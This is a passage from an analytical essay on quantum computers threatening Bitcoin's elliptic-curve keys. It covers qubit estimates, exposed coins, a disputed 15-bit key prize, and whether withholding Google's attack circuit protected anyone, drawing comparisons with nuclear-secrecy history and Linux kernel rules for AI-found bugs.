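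Long-range connections are easier with neutral atoms, which a machine can trap individually and move during a calculation. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the lowest estimate of this kind. Breaking a key on the curve P-256 might take a few days with 26,000 physical qubits, and longer with 10,000 because fewer operations could run at once. The requirements should be similar for the curve secp256k1, whose keys are the same size.

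Such a neutral-atom machine would be too slow to intercept a bitcoin payment. Babbush and colleagues estimate that basic operations are 100 to 1,000 times slower on neutral-atom machines than on superconducting ones. Measurement is especially slow. According to *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026), it takes 1 to 10 milliseconds to read an atom while keeping it cold enough to reuse immediately. Google assumes that a superconducting machine can complete a whole round of error correction in about a microsecond.

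In March 2026, Cain and colleagues described experiments that had computed with hundreds of atoms and trapped more than 6,000. Live Science's *Quantum computers need just 10,000 qubits* likewise describes the best processors as having "just hundreds of qubits". Holding atoms in place is much easier than computing with them accurately, so trapping 6,000 does not mean that a computer with the 10,000 qubits needed is close. A machine with fewer than 1,000 working qubits would have to grow at least 26-fold to reach 26,000, and at least 500-fold to reach half a million.

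Experiments with atoms have already demonstrated the basic operations of an error-corrected computer at error rates low enough for correction to help. The next step is to keep those rates low in much larger arrays, which Caltech's *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026), a short article on the research, says will take further technological advances. These figures are from spring 2026, and the largest machines may have grown since, but closing the gap within months would take an extraordinary jump.

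The big savings come from changing the hardware and the error-correcting code, which in the neutral-atom estimate reduces the machine from half a million qubits to 26,000, about 19-fold. By comparison, eight weeks of improving the circuit saved 2.4 percent of the logical qubits.

### The disputed 15-bit key

On 24 April 2026, the company Project Eleven announced that a quantum computer had broken a tiny elliptic-curve key. It awarded one bitcoin to Giancarlo Lelli, an independent researcher, for recovering a 15-bit private key with a variant of Shor's algorithm on a machine that anyone can use over the internet. Project Eleven (2026) called this the largest public demonstration so far of the kind of attack that threatens Bitcoin. The previous record, set in September 2025, was a 6-bit key.

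Critics soon repeated the result without a quantum computer. Protos' *Project Eleven paid a quantum prize for a random number generator* reports that Yuval Adam, a researcher, replaced the IBM quantum computer's output in Lelli's published code with random numbers from a laptop. The program still found the key in a comparable number of attempts. Jonas Schnelli, a former maintainer of Bitcoin's main software, said he had done the same in about 20 lines of code.

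Random numbers can recover the key because an ordinary computer checks each guess by calculating the matching public key and comparing it with the target. A 15-bit key has 32,767 possible values, so 100,000 random guesses include the right one about 95 percent of the time. Lelli acknowledged in the notes that with enough runs, "random noise alone can recover d with high probability", where d is the private key.

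If the quantum computer had helped find the key, it should have needed noticeably fewer attempts than random guessing did. The comparison leaves no reason to credit the quantum computer with breaking the key, though it doesn't prove that the computer's output contained no information. The method also can't be extended to Bitcoin, because random guessing can't feasibly find a 256-bit key.

Alex Pruden, Project Eleven's chief executive, later called the result "incremental progress in a noisy, early field" and accused critics of changing their criteria after the fact. The company sells tools for replacing vulnerable cryptography, so it benefits when quantum attacks seem close. It is planning another challenge about advanced AI models and quantum attacks on cryptography.

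If Bitcoin users wait until a quantum computer convincingly breaks a somewhat larger key, such as a 32-bit one, it could already be too late to switch. Babbush and colleagues argue that progress comes in jumps, as engineers solve one scaling problem after another. If a team solves them all before it attempts a 32-bit key, a 256-bit key could follow soon afterwards. They add that the most advanced teams may not publish such demonstrations at all.

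### Which keys could an attacker reach?

With a slow machine, an attacker could attack only public keys that are already visible. The earliest type of bitcoin address puts the key itself on the public ledger, and a little over 1.7 million bitcoin, nearly 9 percent of the total, are still in such addresses. Later types show only a hash of the key, which Shor's algorithm can't reverse. The key becomes visible when the owner spends from the address, so any coins left there, or sent there later, are exposed. Taproot, a 2021 upgrade, brought back the weakness by putting a form of the public key on the ledger.

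Babbush and colleagues estimate that about 6.9 million bitcoin, roughly a third of all bitcoin, are exposed in one of these ways. A thief breaking these keys one at a time would get through them faster using a circuit with fewer gates. At the speeds in the table, a superconducting machine could break about 120 keys a day with the adapted circuit, compared with about 90 using Google's lower-gate design.

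Owners can protect themselves from slow machines by moving their coins to a new address that hides the public key, and not reusing that address after spending from it. They would still be vulnerable to a fast machine for a few minutes after each payment. Full protection requires new signatures that quantum computers can't forge. Neither measure helps if the owner has lost the private key or died without passing it on. Babbush and colleagues estimate that up to 2.3 million bitcoin are dormant and exposed.

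Some systems outside Bitcoin have a different weakness because they rely on fixed public numbers whose underlying secret everyone was supposed to destroy. Even a slow quantum computer could recover that secret in a single run, and the attacker could then keep exploiting the system with an ordinary computer. Babbush and colleagues give as examples the privacy service Tornado Cash and the method Ethereum uses to check that data is available.

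The deadlines for replacing vulnerable cryptography are mostly a few years away:

| Who | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Google | quantum-secure by 2029 |
| US federal guidance | new digital signatures in sensitive federal systems by 2031 |
| Draft from NIST, the US standards agency | existing public-key algorithms at the 112-bit security level discouraged after 2030 and disallowed after 2035 |

Project Eleven reports the Google date, and Long and colleagues summarise the government ones. According to Protos, the deadlines set by companies, including Google, Cloudflare and IBM, cluster between 2029 and the very early 2030s. None of these dates binds Bitcoin, which has no central authority and can change its rules only if enough of its users agree. The new signatures also take up more space, and past proposals that increased demands on the network have split the community.

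These deadlines may not be early enough. Long and colleagues cite a study that their co-author Pierre-Luc Dallaire-Demers wrote with others. It puts the first attack on a 256-bit key between 2027 and 2033, given certain assumptions about hardware and error correction. The early end of that range is before any of the deadlines. An attack that early would require a very rapid increase from today's hundreds of working qubits, so the later years seem more plausible, but even those leave little time for a currency that hasn't agreed on a plan.

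### Could whoever builds the machine design the circuit?

A published circuit may make little difference, partly because anyone able to build the quantum computer needed to run it could probably design the circuit too. Building the computer would take a large organisation with years of funding and experts in physics, electronics and error correction. It could also hire a few specialists in quantum arithmetic. Schrottenloher matched Google's circuits within two months of the announcement, far less time than it would take to build the computer.

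This argument is persuasive when the attacker is a government or a large company that builds its own machine, but less so when the attacker gets access to somebody else's. Babbush and colleagues expect that, as the barriers fall, latecomers may try to catch up quickly, possibly with stolen designs. A group that had copied its hardware might not have specialists in quantum arithmetic. Others could rent time, as Lelli did on IBM's computer. A tested public circuit would save either group real work, although a company renting out a machine of this size could check what its customers were running.

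A better circuit can also bring the first attack forward, because a smaller machine is enough to run it. Suppose, for illustration, that the number of usable qubits doubles every year. Needing 2.4 percent fewer qubits would then bring the date forward by about two weeks. Google's announcement lowered the estimate from about 9 million physical qubits to fewer than half a million, which at the same rate would bring the date forward by more than four years.

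The assumption of steady growth is crude, and Google's reduction came partly from better error correction and from assuming a different type of hardware. But the calculation shows that it is reasonable to fear that a reduction as large as Google's will bring attacks forward. The competition's circuit gives much less reason for that fear, because it mainly makes the attack faster on a machine of nearly the same size.

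Further improvements could still together bring an attacker much closer to breaking a key. Babbush and colleagues point out that researchers have studied quantum attacks on elliptic curves much less than those on RSA, so there may be more improvements to find.

### A weapon design without the material

The US government once tested how far people could get in designing a weapon they had no means of building. In 1964, the Lawrence Livermore laboratory asked two physicists with recent doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon using only unclassified sources. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The National Security Archive (2025), which published newly declassified records of this Nth Country Experiment, estimates the total effort at three person-years.

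The laboratory's supervising committee communicated with the physicists only in writing, so that nobody could give away an answer through a facial expression. The physicists finished in 1967 and learned only after their final briefing that experts thought the weapon would have worked, with an explosive force of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb's.

As with the circuit, the designers benefited from knowing that a solution existed. They said that this, and the large technical literature published since 1945, gave them an advantage over the physicists of the Second World War. They were also unusually able. Asked whether any three physicists could have done it, James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the report, suggested not, and said that these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates.

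But they had no material to make a weapon from. A study attached to their report found that producing it would be the main expense. The plant would have cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, and would have employed several hundred people. The National Security Archive says that access to this material is still the biggest barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons.

Similarly, a small group can produce the design of the competition circuit but not the machine it needs. But the circuit is easier to pass on than a weapon design. Frank thought even stolen blueprints would convey only part of what another country needed, because so much of the skill comes from practice. A circuit file contains every step of the addition, and anyone can test it on an ordinary computer, although running it on a real quantum computer would still take a lot of practical skill.

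The barriers also differ. Governments try to stop weapons material from spreading, whereas companies in several countries are openly competing to build larger quantum computers. Some already rent out small ones, so attackers may eventually get access to the machine they lack today, even if they could never have built it.

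## Does withholding a result still protect anyone?

Withholding a result can protect people, but only if it stays secret until someone could use it. Schrottenloher matched Google's circuits within two months, when no quantum computer was nearly large enough to run them, so the delay prevented no thefts. Two months of secrecy could be very valuable for a software flaw, because an attacker can use the details on the day they come out.

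### The case for withholding

The best argument for Google's decision is that defenders and attackers need different information. A company that has to replace its signatures needs to know how large a quantum computer would have to be to threaten them and how fast it would work. It doesn't need the list of gates that an attacker would need.

Defenders also need a lot of time. In a comment on Scott Aaronson's blog, Gidney complains that Bitcoin adopted vulnerable signatures 15 years after Shor published his algorithm, that Ethereum did the same six years after that, and that companies are still releasing vulnerable products. He concedes that standards for quantum-safe cryptography didn't exist until 2024. Aaronson, a quantum computing researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, writes in *Will you heed my warnings NOW?* that hardware experts he trusts now think a machine able to break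 deployed cryptography ought to be possible by around 2029. He adds that the companies building these machines have no plans to slow down to let defenders catch up. If the experts are right, keeping a circuit secret into the early 2030s could protect everyone who switched late.

Withholding a result also keeps the choice open, because publication can't be undone. Google could still release its circuits later. In March 2026 nobody knew how long the secret would last, and being cautious for a few months seemed to have little downside.

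It's harder to argue that a short delay helps when systems take years to replace. Two months is long enough for most people to install a patch, but it hardly matters in a migration that may run until 2035. The longer defenders take, the less likely the result is to stay secret until they finish.

The warning also left out when an attack would become feasible. Defenders need that date at least as much as they need a qubit count, but the proof couldn't provide it. On a public post-quantum cryptography mailing list hosted by the US standards agency NIST, Simon (2026), in *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?*, asked how much time lay between a feasible attack and Google's own 2029 deadline for switching. The paper doesn't include an estimate. Justin Drake, one of its co-authors, later gave his own, which EtherWorld reports as a 10 percent chance of a working attack by 2030 and a 50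 percent chance by 2032.

Withholding a result might still slow later improvements to it. Trail of Bits point out that detailed papers are easier to improve on, and they consider this a drawback of Google's approach. Someone worried about attacks could see the slowdown as a benefit, since the competition made most of its progress after Schrottenloher had explained the method, though that benefit also ends when somebody else publishes.

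### Gidney's reasons for giving it up

Gidney enjoyed publishing the proofs, but on the day the reconstruction appeared, he wrote that doing so had negligible benefits and that researchers "should just publish openly". He gives four reasons, some stronger than others.

He first argues that related papers leak the idea, so withholding one result means withholding others. To protect its point addition, Google would also have had to withhold its paper on Decoded Quantum Interferometry or remove the division method from it. That leak was decisive here, but it depended on what had already been published. A technique with no harmless use and no related earlier paper could stay secret for longer.

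Something similar happened without AI in October 2017, when researchers announced that millions of RSA keys from an Infineon software library were weak. They said an attack on a 1024-bit key would take less than three months on a single processor core, but held back the method for a later paper. In *Reconstructing ROCA*, Bernstein and Lange (2017) tested how quickly someone could develop the attack from that limited disclosure. TechBeacon's *ROCA #fail* quotes a passage saying they had it running faster than the original "within a week". SecurityWeek puts the gain at 5 to 25 percent for 2048-bit keys and reports their view that attackers could have worked out the whole attack from a paper published in 2016. Estonia's national identity cards relied on the faulty code, and a country needs more than a week to replace its identity cards.

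Gidney's second reason is that secrecy attracts attention, which is often called the Streisand effect. How much this matters depends on how many people can act on their curiosity. In April 2026, Ben Goertzel, who runs the AI company SingularityNET, guessed that perhaps ten to twenty groups worldwide had the deepest expertise in this kind of circuit. More than a hundred people took part in the competition, many of whom could do so only because agents wrote the code.

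But a specialist, not the crowd, uncovered the secret, and he would probably have read Google's paper however it was published. The extra attention explains the later improvements better than it explains the leak. That could change once agents get better at connecting papers from different fields, because anyone curious could then attempt the step that took a specialist here.

There is some evidence that the announcement mattered more than the earlier paper. Gidney had found his point addition about ten months before Google announced it, and the paper with the division method was public for the last five of those months. Nobody published a match during that time, but one appeared two months after the announcement. This is only one case, and somebody may have found the method earlier and said nothing.

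The proof came with a testing program that also helped the searchers, a benefit Gidney doesn't list. According to EtherWorld, the competition reused that program to check its entries. Eigen Labs could have written its own, so Google's release saved some work but probably didn't decide the outcome.

Third, knowing that a solution exists helps others find it. A day after the announcement, Aaronson doubted that secrecy would help for long once other groups knew that a smaller circuit was possible. Google could have revealed slightly less by giving a single ceiling of 1,500 qubits and 100 million gates for the whole attack. That would have warned defenders almost as well and been a vaguer clue to how the division fits into memory, but rivals would still have known that a big improvement was possible.

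The last reason is coercion, because publishing a secret removes any motive to force it out of someone. Cryptographers jokingly call beating someone until they reveal a secret "rubber-hose cryptanalysis", and a proof with names on it identifies possible targets. Gidney is thinking of a world in which the quantum computer already exists. The danger is small now, since a stolen circuit is useless without the machine and a government could hire specialists more easily than it could kidnap them. But the danger grows as the hardware improves, so a secret that is safe to hold in 2026 might not be in 2032.

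### The uranium memo

Before Google's announcement, Aaronson had warned that people who estimate the qubits and gates needed to break real cryptosystems would at some point stop publishing their estimates, and said that point might already have passed. In *More on whether useful quantum computing is “imminent”*, he compares this to the history of nuclear fission. Otto Frisch and Lise Meitner published their explanation of fission in *Nature* in February 1939. In March 1940, Frisch and Rudolf Peierls estimated how much uranium-235 a bomb would need, and they sent the answer only through military channels.

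*On reducing the cost of breaking RSA-2048 to 100,000 physical qubits* recounts a Facebook exchange about whether to keep publishing. Its author had suggested that it might be time to discuss the question, and Nadia Heninger told him that cryptographers had argued about it for decades and had come down firmly in favour of publication, after a waiting period that is often 90 days. Her arguments moved him towards thinking that groups with better attacks should probably just disclose them. He saw a risk that hackers could run a published circuit on a rented quantum computer, but he weighed this against the loud public warning that publication gives.

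He thought of the comparison again when he heard about Google's proof in advance. In *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, he writes that the security experts he most respects responded by again telling him to publish, and said that a fright might be what users of vulnerable systems need. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* says he "oscillated" between advocating total non-disclosure and full transparency. That seems a little unfair, because his warning reads more like a prediction than a recommendation, and he explains what changed his mind.

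A deeper problem with the analogy is that Google published the equivalent of what Frisch and Peierls hid. They hid the amount of uranium needed for a bomb, which was the dangerous part because it showed that a bomb was practical. The equivalent in Google's case is the number of qubits. Jeff, a commenter on Aaronson's blog, made the related objection that the two physicists were hiding the very possibility of a bomb, whereas everyone already knows that a large quantum computer could break these keys. The public also couldn't have done much to protect itself with the 1940 figure, but people who learn that their signatures are at risk can replace them.

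### Censorship, publicity or an open door

Drake made the harshest criticism, although his name is on the paper. After the reconstruction, he called Google's approach a historic example of "academic censorship with ZK" (zero-knowledge). EtherWorld reports that he also said Gidney withheld his discovery because of pressure to censor it. Bankless' *Justin Drake Puts Quantum Q Day Odds at 50 by 2032* also links the secrecy to Google's contact with the US government.

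The public record doesn't show that anyone forced the authors to keep quiet, as "censorship" suggests. Babbush and Neven say only that Google "engaged with" the government. Gidney admits he was easy to persuade, because he had always wanted to publish a zero-knowledge proof. Drake may know more than he has said. But even if the decision was voluntary, it had one of the effects Drake objects to, because for two months other researchers could neither check the method nor build on it.

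Within about a week of the announcement, Goertzel had argued in *Google's Quantum Crypto Paper Tells You Quite a Lot* that the secret wouldn't hold, because the published bounds and design details had turned an open research question into a "bounded search problem". He guessed that three to five specialists could get within two or three times Google's gate count in six to twelve months. He thought Google's caution was sensible but favoured openness as the default, since secrecy protects a result only briefly if others can make the same discovery. His company is building a blockchain that it advertises as ready for quantum computers, so he had a reason to make the threat sound close.

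He was right about the outcome but too cautious about the speed, as one specialist did better in two months. His account of how it would happen fits less well. The design choices he lists, such as which coordinates to use and when to clear scratch qubits, don't include record-and-replay division. He also thought Google's circuits used Montgomery's trick, which shares one inversion among several calculations, but according to the paper, its main estimates leave this out.

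Goertzel also argues that an attacker doesn't need to match Google's circuit exactly. A circuit with twice as many gates would break a key in 18 minutes instead of nine. The extra time makes no difference for old, exposed keys, but it would reduce the chance of breaking a bitcoin payment's key before the next block from about 41 percent to 17 percent. Withholding the best circuit therefore protects people making payments more than holders of old, exposed keys, even if rivals come close to matching it.

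Cryptographers on the NIST list were mostly unimpressed by the secrecy, though for different reasons. Simon said he usually doubts attacks whose details are missing, but took this one more seriously because of its authors. Marcel Tiepelt didn't find the figures surprising, since a detailed 2025 paper on attacking RSA had reached similar ones. Marin Ivezic defended the proof as responsible and as arguably better evidence than peer review for this kind of claim. Two weeks later, Trail of Bits forged such a proof. Jeffrey Burdges saw no need for responsible disclosure, because a state-backed attacker could hire people to reproduce the work. He thought the proof was a good way to get publicity and gain time to finish other papers. He gave no evidence for that motive, but his point about hiring is hard to answer when the attacker is a government.

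### Who learns what

Researchers with a dangerous result have more options than publishing it or hiding it. The table includes Google's approach for comparison.

| Option | What the public learns | Who has the design | How reconstruction affects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open publication | cost and design | everyone | nothing is left to reconstruct |
| Delayed release | cost now, design on a set date | the finders, then everyone | it can end the delay early |
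| Affected parties first | nothing until they have had time to act | the finders and the makers of vulnerable systems | attackers may be ready before the makers are |
| Access for vetted researchers | cost, with the reviewers' opinion | the finders and chosen outsiders | a public version makes vetting pointless |
| Proof without the design | cost, with evidence | the finders | rivals know that it is possible |
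| Silence | nothing | the finders | it can happen without defenders noticing |

Telling the affected parties first works well for software because the maker needs the technical details to write a fix. With quantum attacks, the fix is to adopt new signatures, and nobody needs Google's circuit to do that. There are also too many affected parties to tell in private, and a system like Bitcoin has nobody in charge who could act on the secret.

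A delayed release at least commits the finders to a date. Trail of Bits say the usual practice in software is to wait 30 days after a patch is available before publishing full details, which gives people time to install it and keeps the details from low-skill attackers. They add that a zero-knowledge proof doesn't replace eventual disclosure, because defenders also learn from the details. Agents that can rebuild an attack from the patch weaken the protection that the delay provides, but they don't remove it while working attacks remain much harder to build than crashes. For the circuit, the 90 days that Heninger mentioned would have ended on 29 June, four weeks after Schrottenloher's preprint.

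Vetted researchers could have answered some questions that the proof left open, such as how often Google's circuits fail. But whoever chooses those researchers can easily miss useful people. Keegan Ryan of Trail of Bits found the faults in Google's testing program because Google had published it with good instructions. He is a security researcher who thanked Google's team for putting up with his naive questions about quantum algorithms, so a list of quantum specialists might well have left him out. Giving more people access also gives attackers more people to bribe, hack or threaten.

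Saying nothing about a result avoids drawing attention to it or revealing that an answer exists, and the ten quiet months before Google's announcement suggest that this can work for a while. But silence also leaves defenders with an estimate that is too high, which is harder to justify when, as here, they have a way to protect themselves.

Publishing a circuit that nobody can run yet therefore seems to sacrifice very little protection. Defenders get the same warning and can check it for themselves, while attackers gain a design they would probably have had long before they had the machine to run it. Secrecy is more useful for a flaw in software that people are using today, because even a few days can let the maker finish the patch.

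### Rules that assume rediscovery

Google's Babbush and Neven urged other research teams to follow the company's approach. Some open-source developers took the opposite direction in the spring of 2026, when they began to assume that if one person has used AI to find a flaw, others have found it too.

The reason was a flood of duplicate reports. In April, Linux kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman (greg k-h, 2026) wrote that different groups were reporting the same flaw within the few days it took to merge a fix. Someone else in that discussion argued that developers should treat any flaw found by a language model as already public. In early May, Linux creator Linus Torvalds suggested making that a rule for kernel security bugs. Tarreau (2026), in *Documentation*, welcomed the idea with reservations and said it would help the kernel's security team a lot.

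The Linux kernel's documentation now says that people who find a vulnerability with AI tools should treat it as public and report it directly to the developers responsible for that code, with a tested way to reproduce it, according to Tom's Hardware. Torvalds wrote that such bugs are "pretty much by definition not secret". Several researchers often find the same bug on the same day, according to the documentation as reported in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*. The private security list remains for urgent bugs that are easy to exploit and threaten many users, according to Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use*.

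Other software maintainers also appear to agree that an embargo is pointless for a bug that is trivial for others to find, according to Coopersmith (2026), a security engineer at Oracle. They include the makers of BIND, Unbound and PowerDNS, three programs that help computers look up internet addresses.

These rules are partly meant to reduce workload. Torvalds complained that duplicates had made the private list almost unmanageable, because people who can't see each other's reports keep sending the same ones. A project could therefore want the change even if secrecy still offered some protection. But the duplicates are good evidence that secrecy often offers none, because if well-meaning researchers find the same bug within days of each other, other people are probably looking too.

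The kernel's rule depends on how somebody found a flaw, which may predict how long a secret will last better than the flaw's danger does. If the finder used a tool that anyone can buy on code that anyone can read, other people can repeat the search whether or not they hear about the result. Gidney's point addition was harder to repeat because it came from a specialist with years of practice, and nobody matched it until Google announced it. WarpSpeed's circuit is somewhere in between, because an AI system found it while working on a problem that anyone can download, but doubleAI hasn't made that system public. The circuit may stay secret until ordinary agents are as good.
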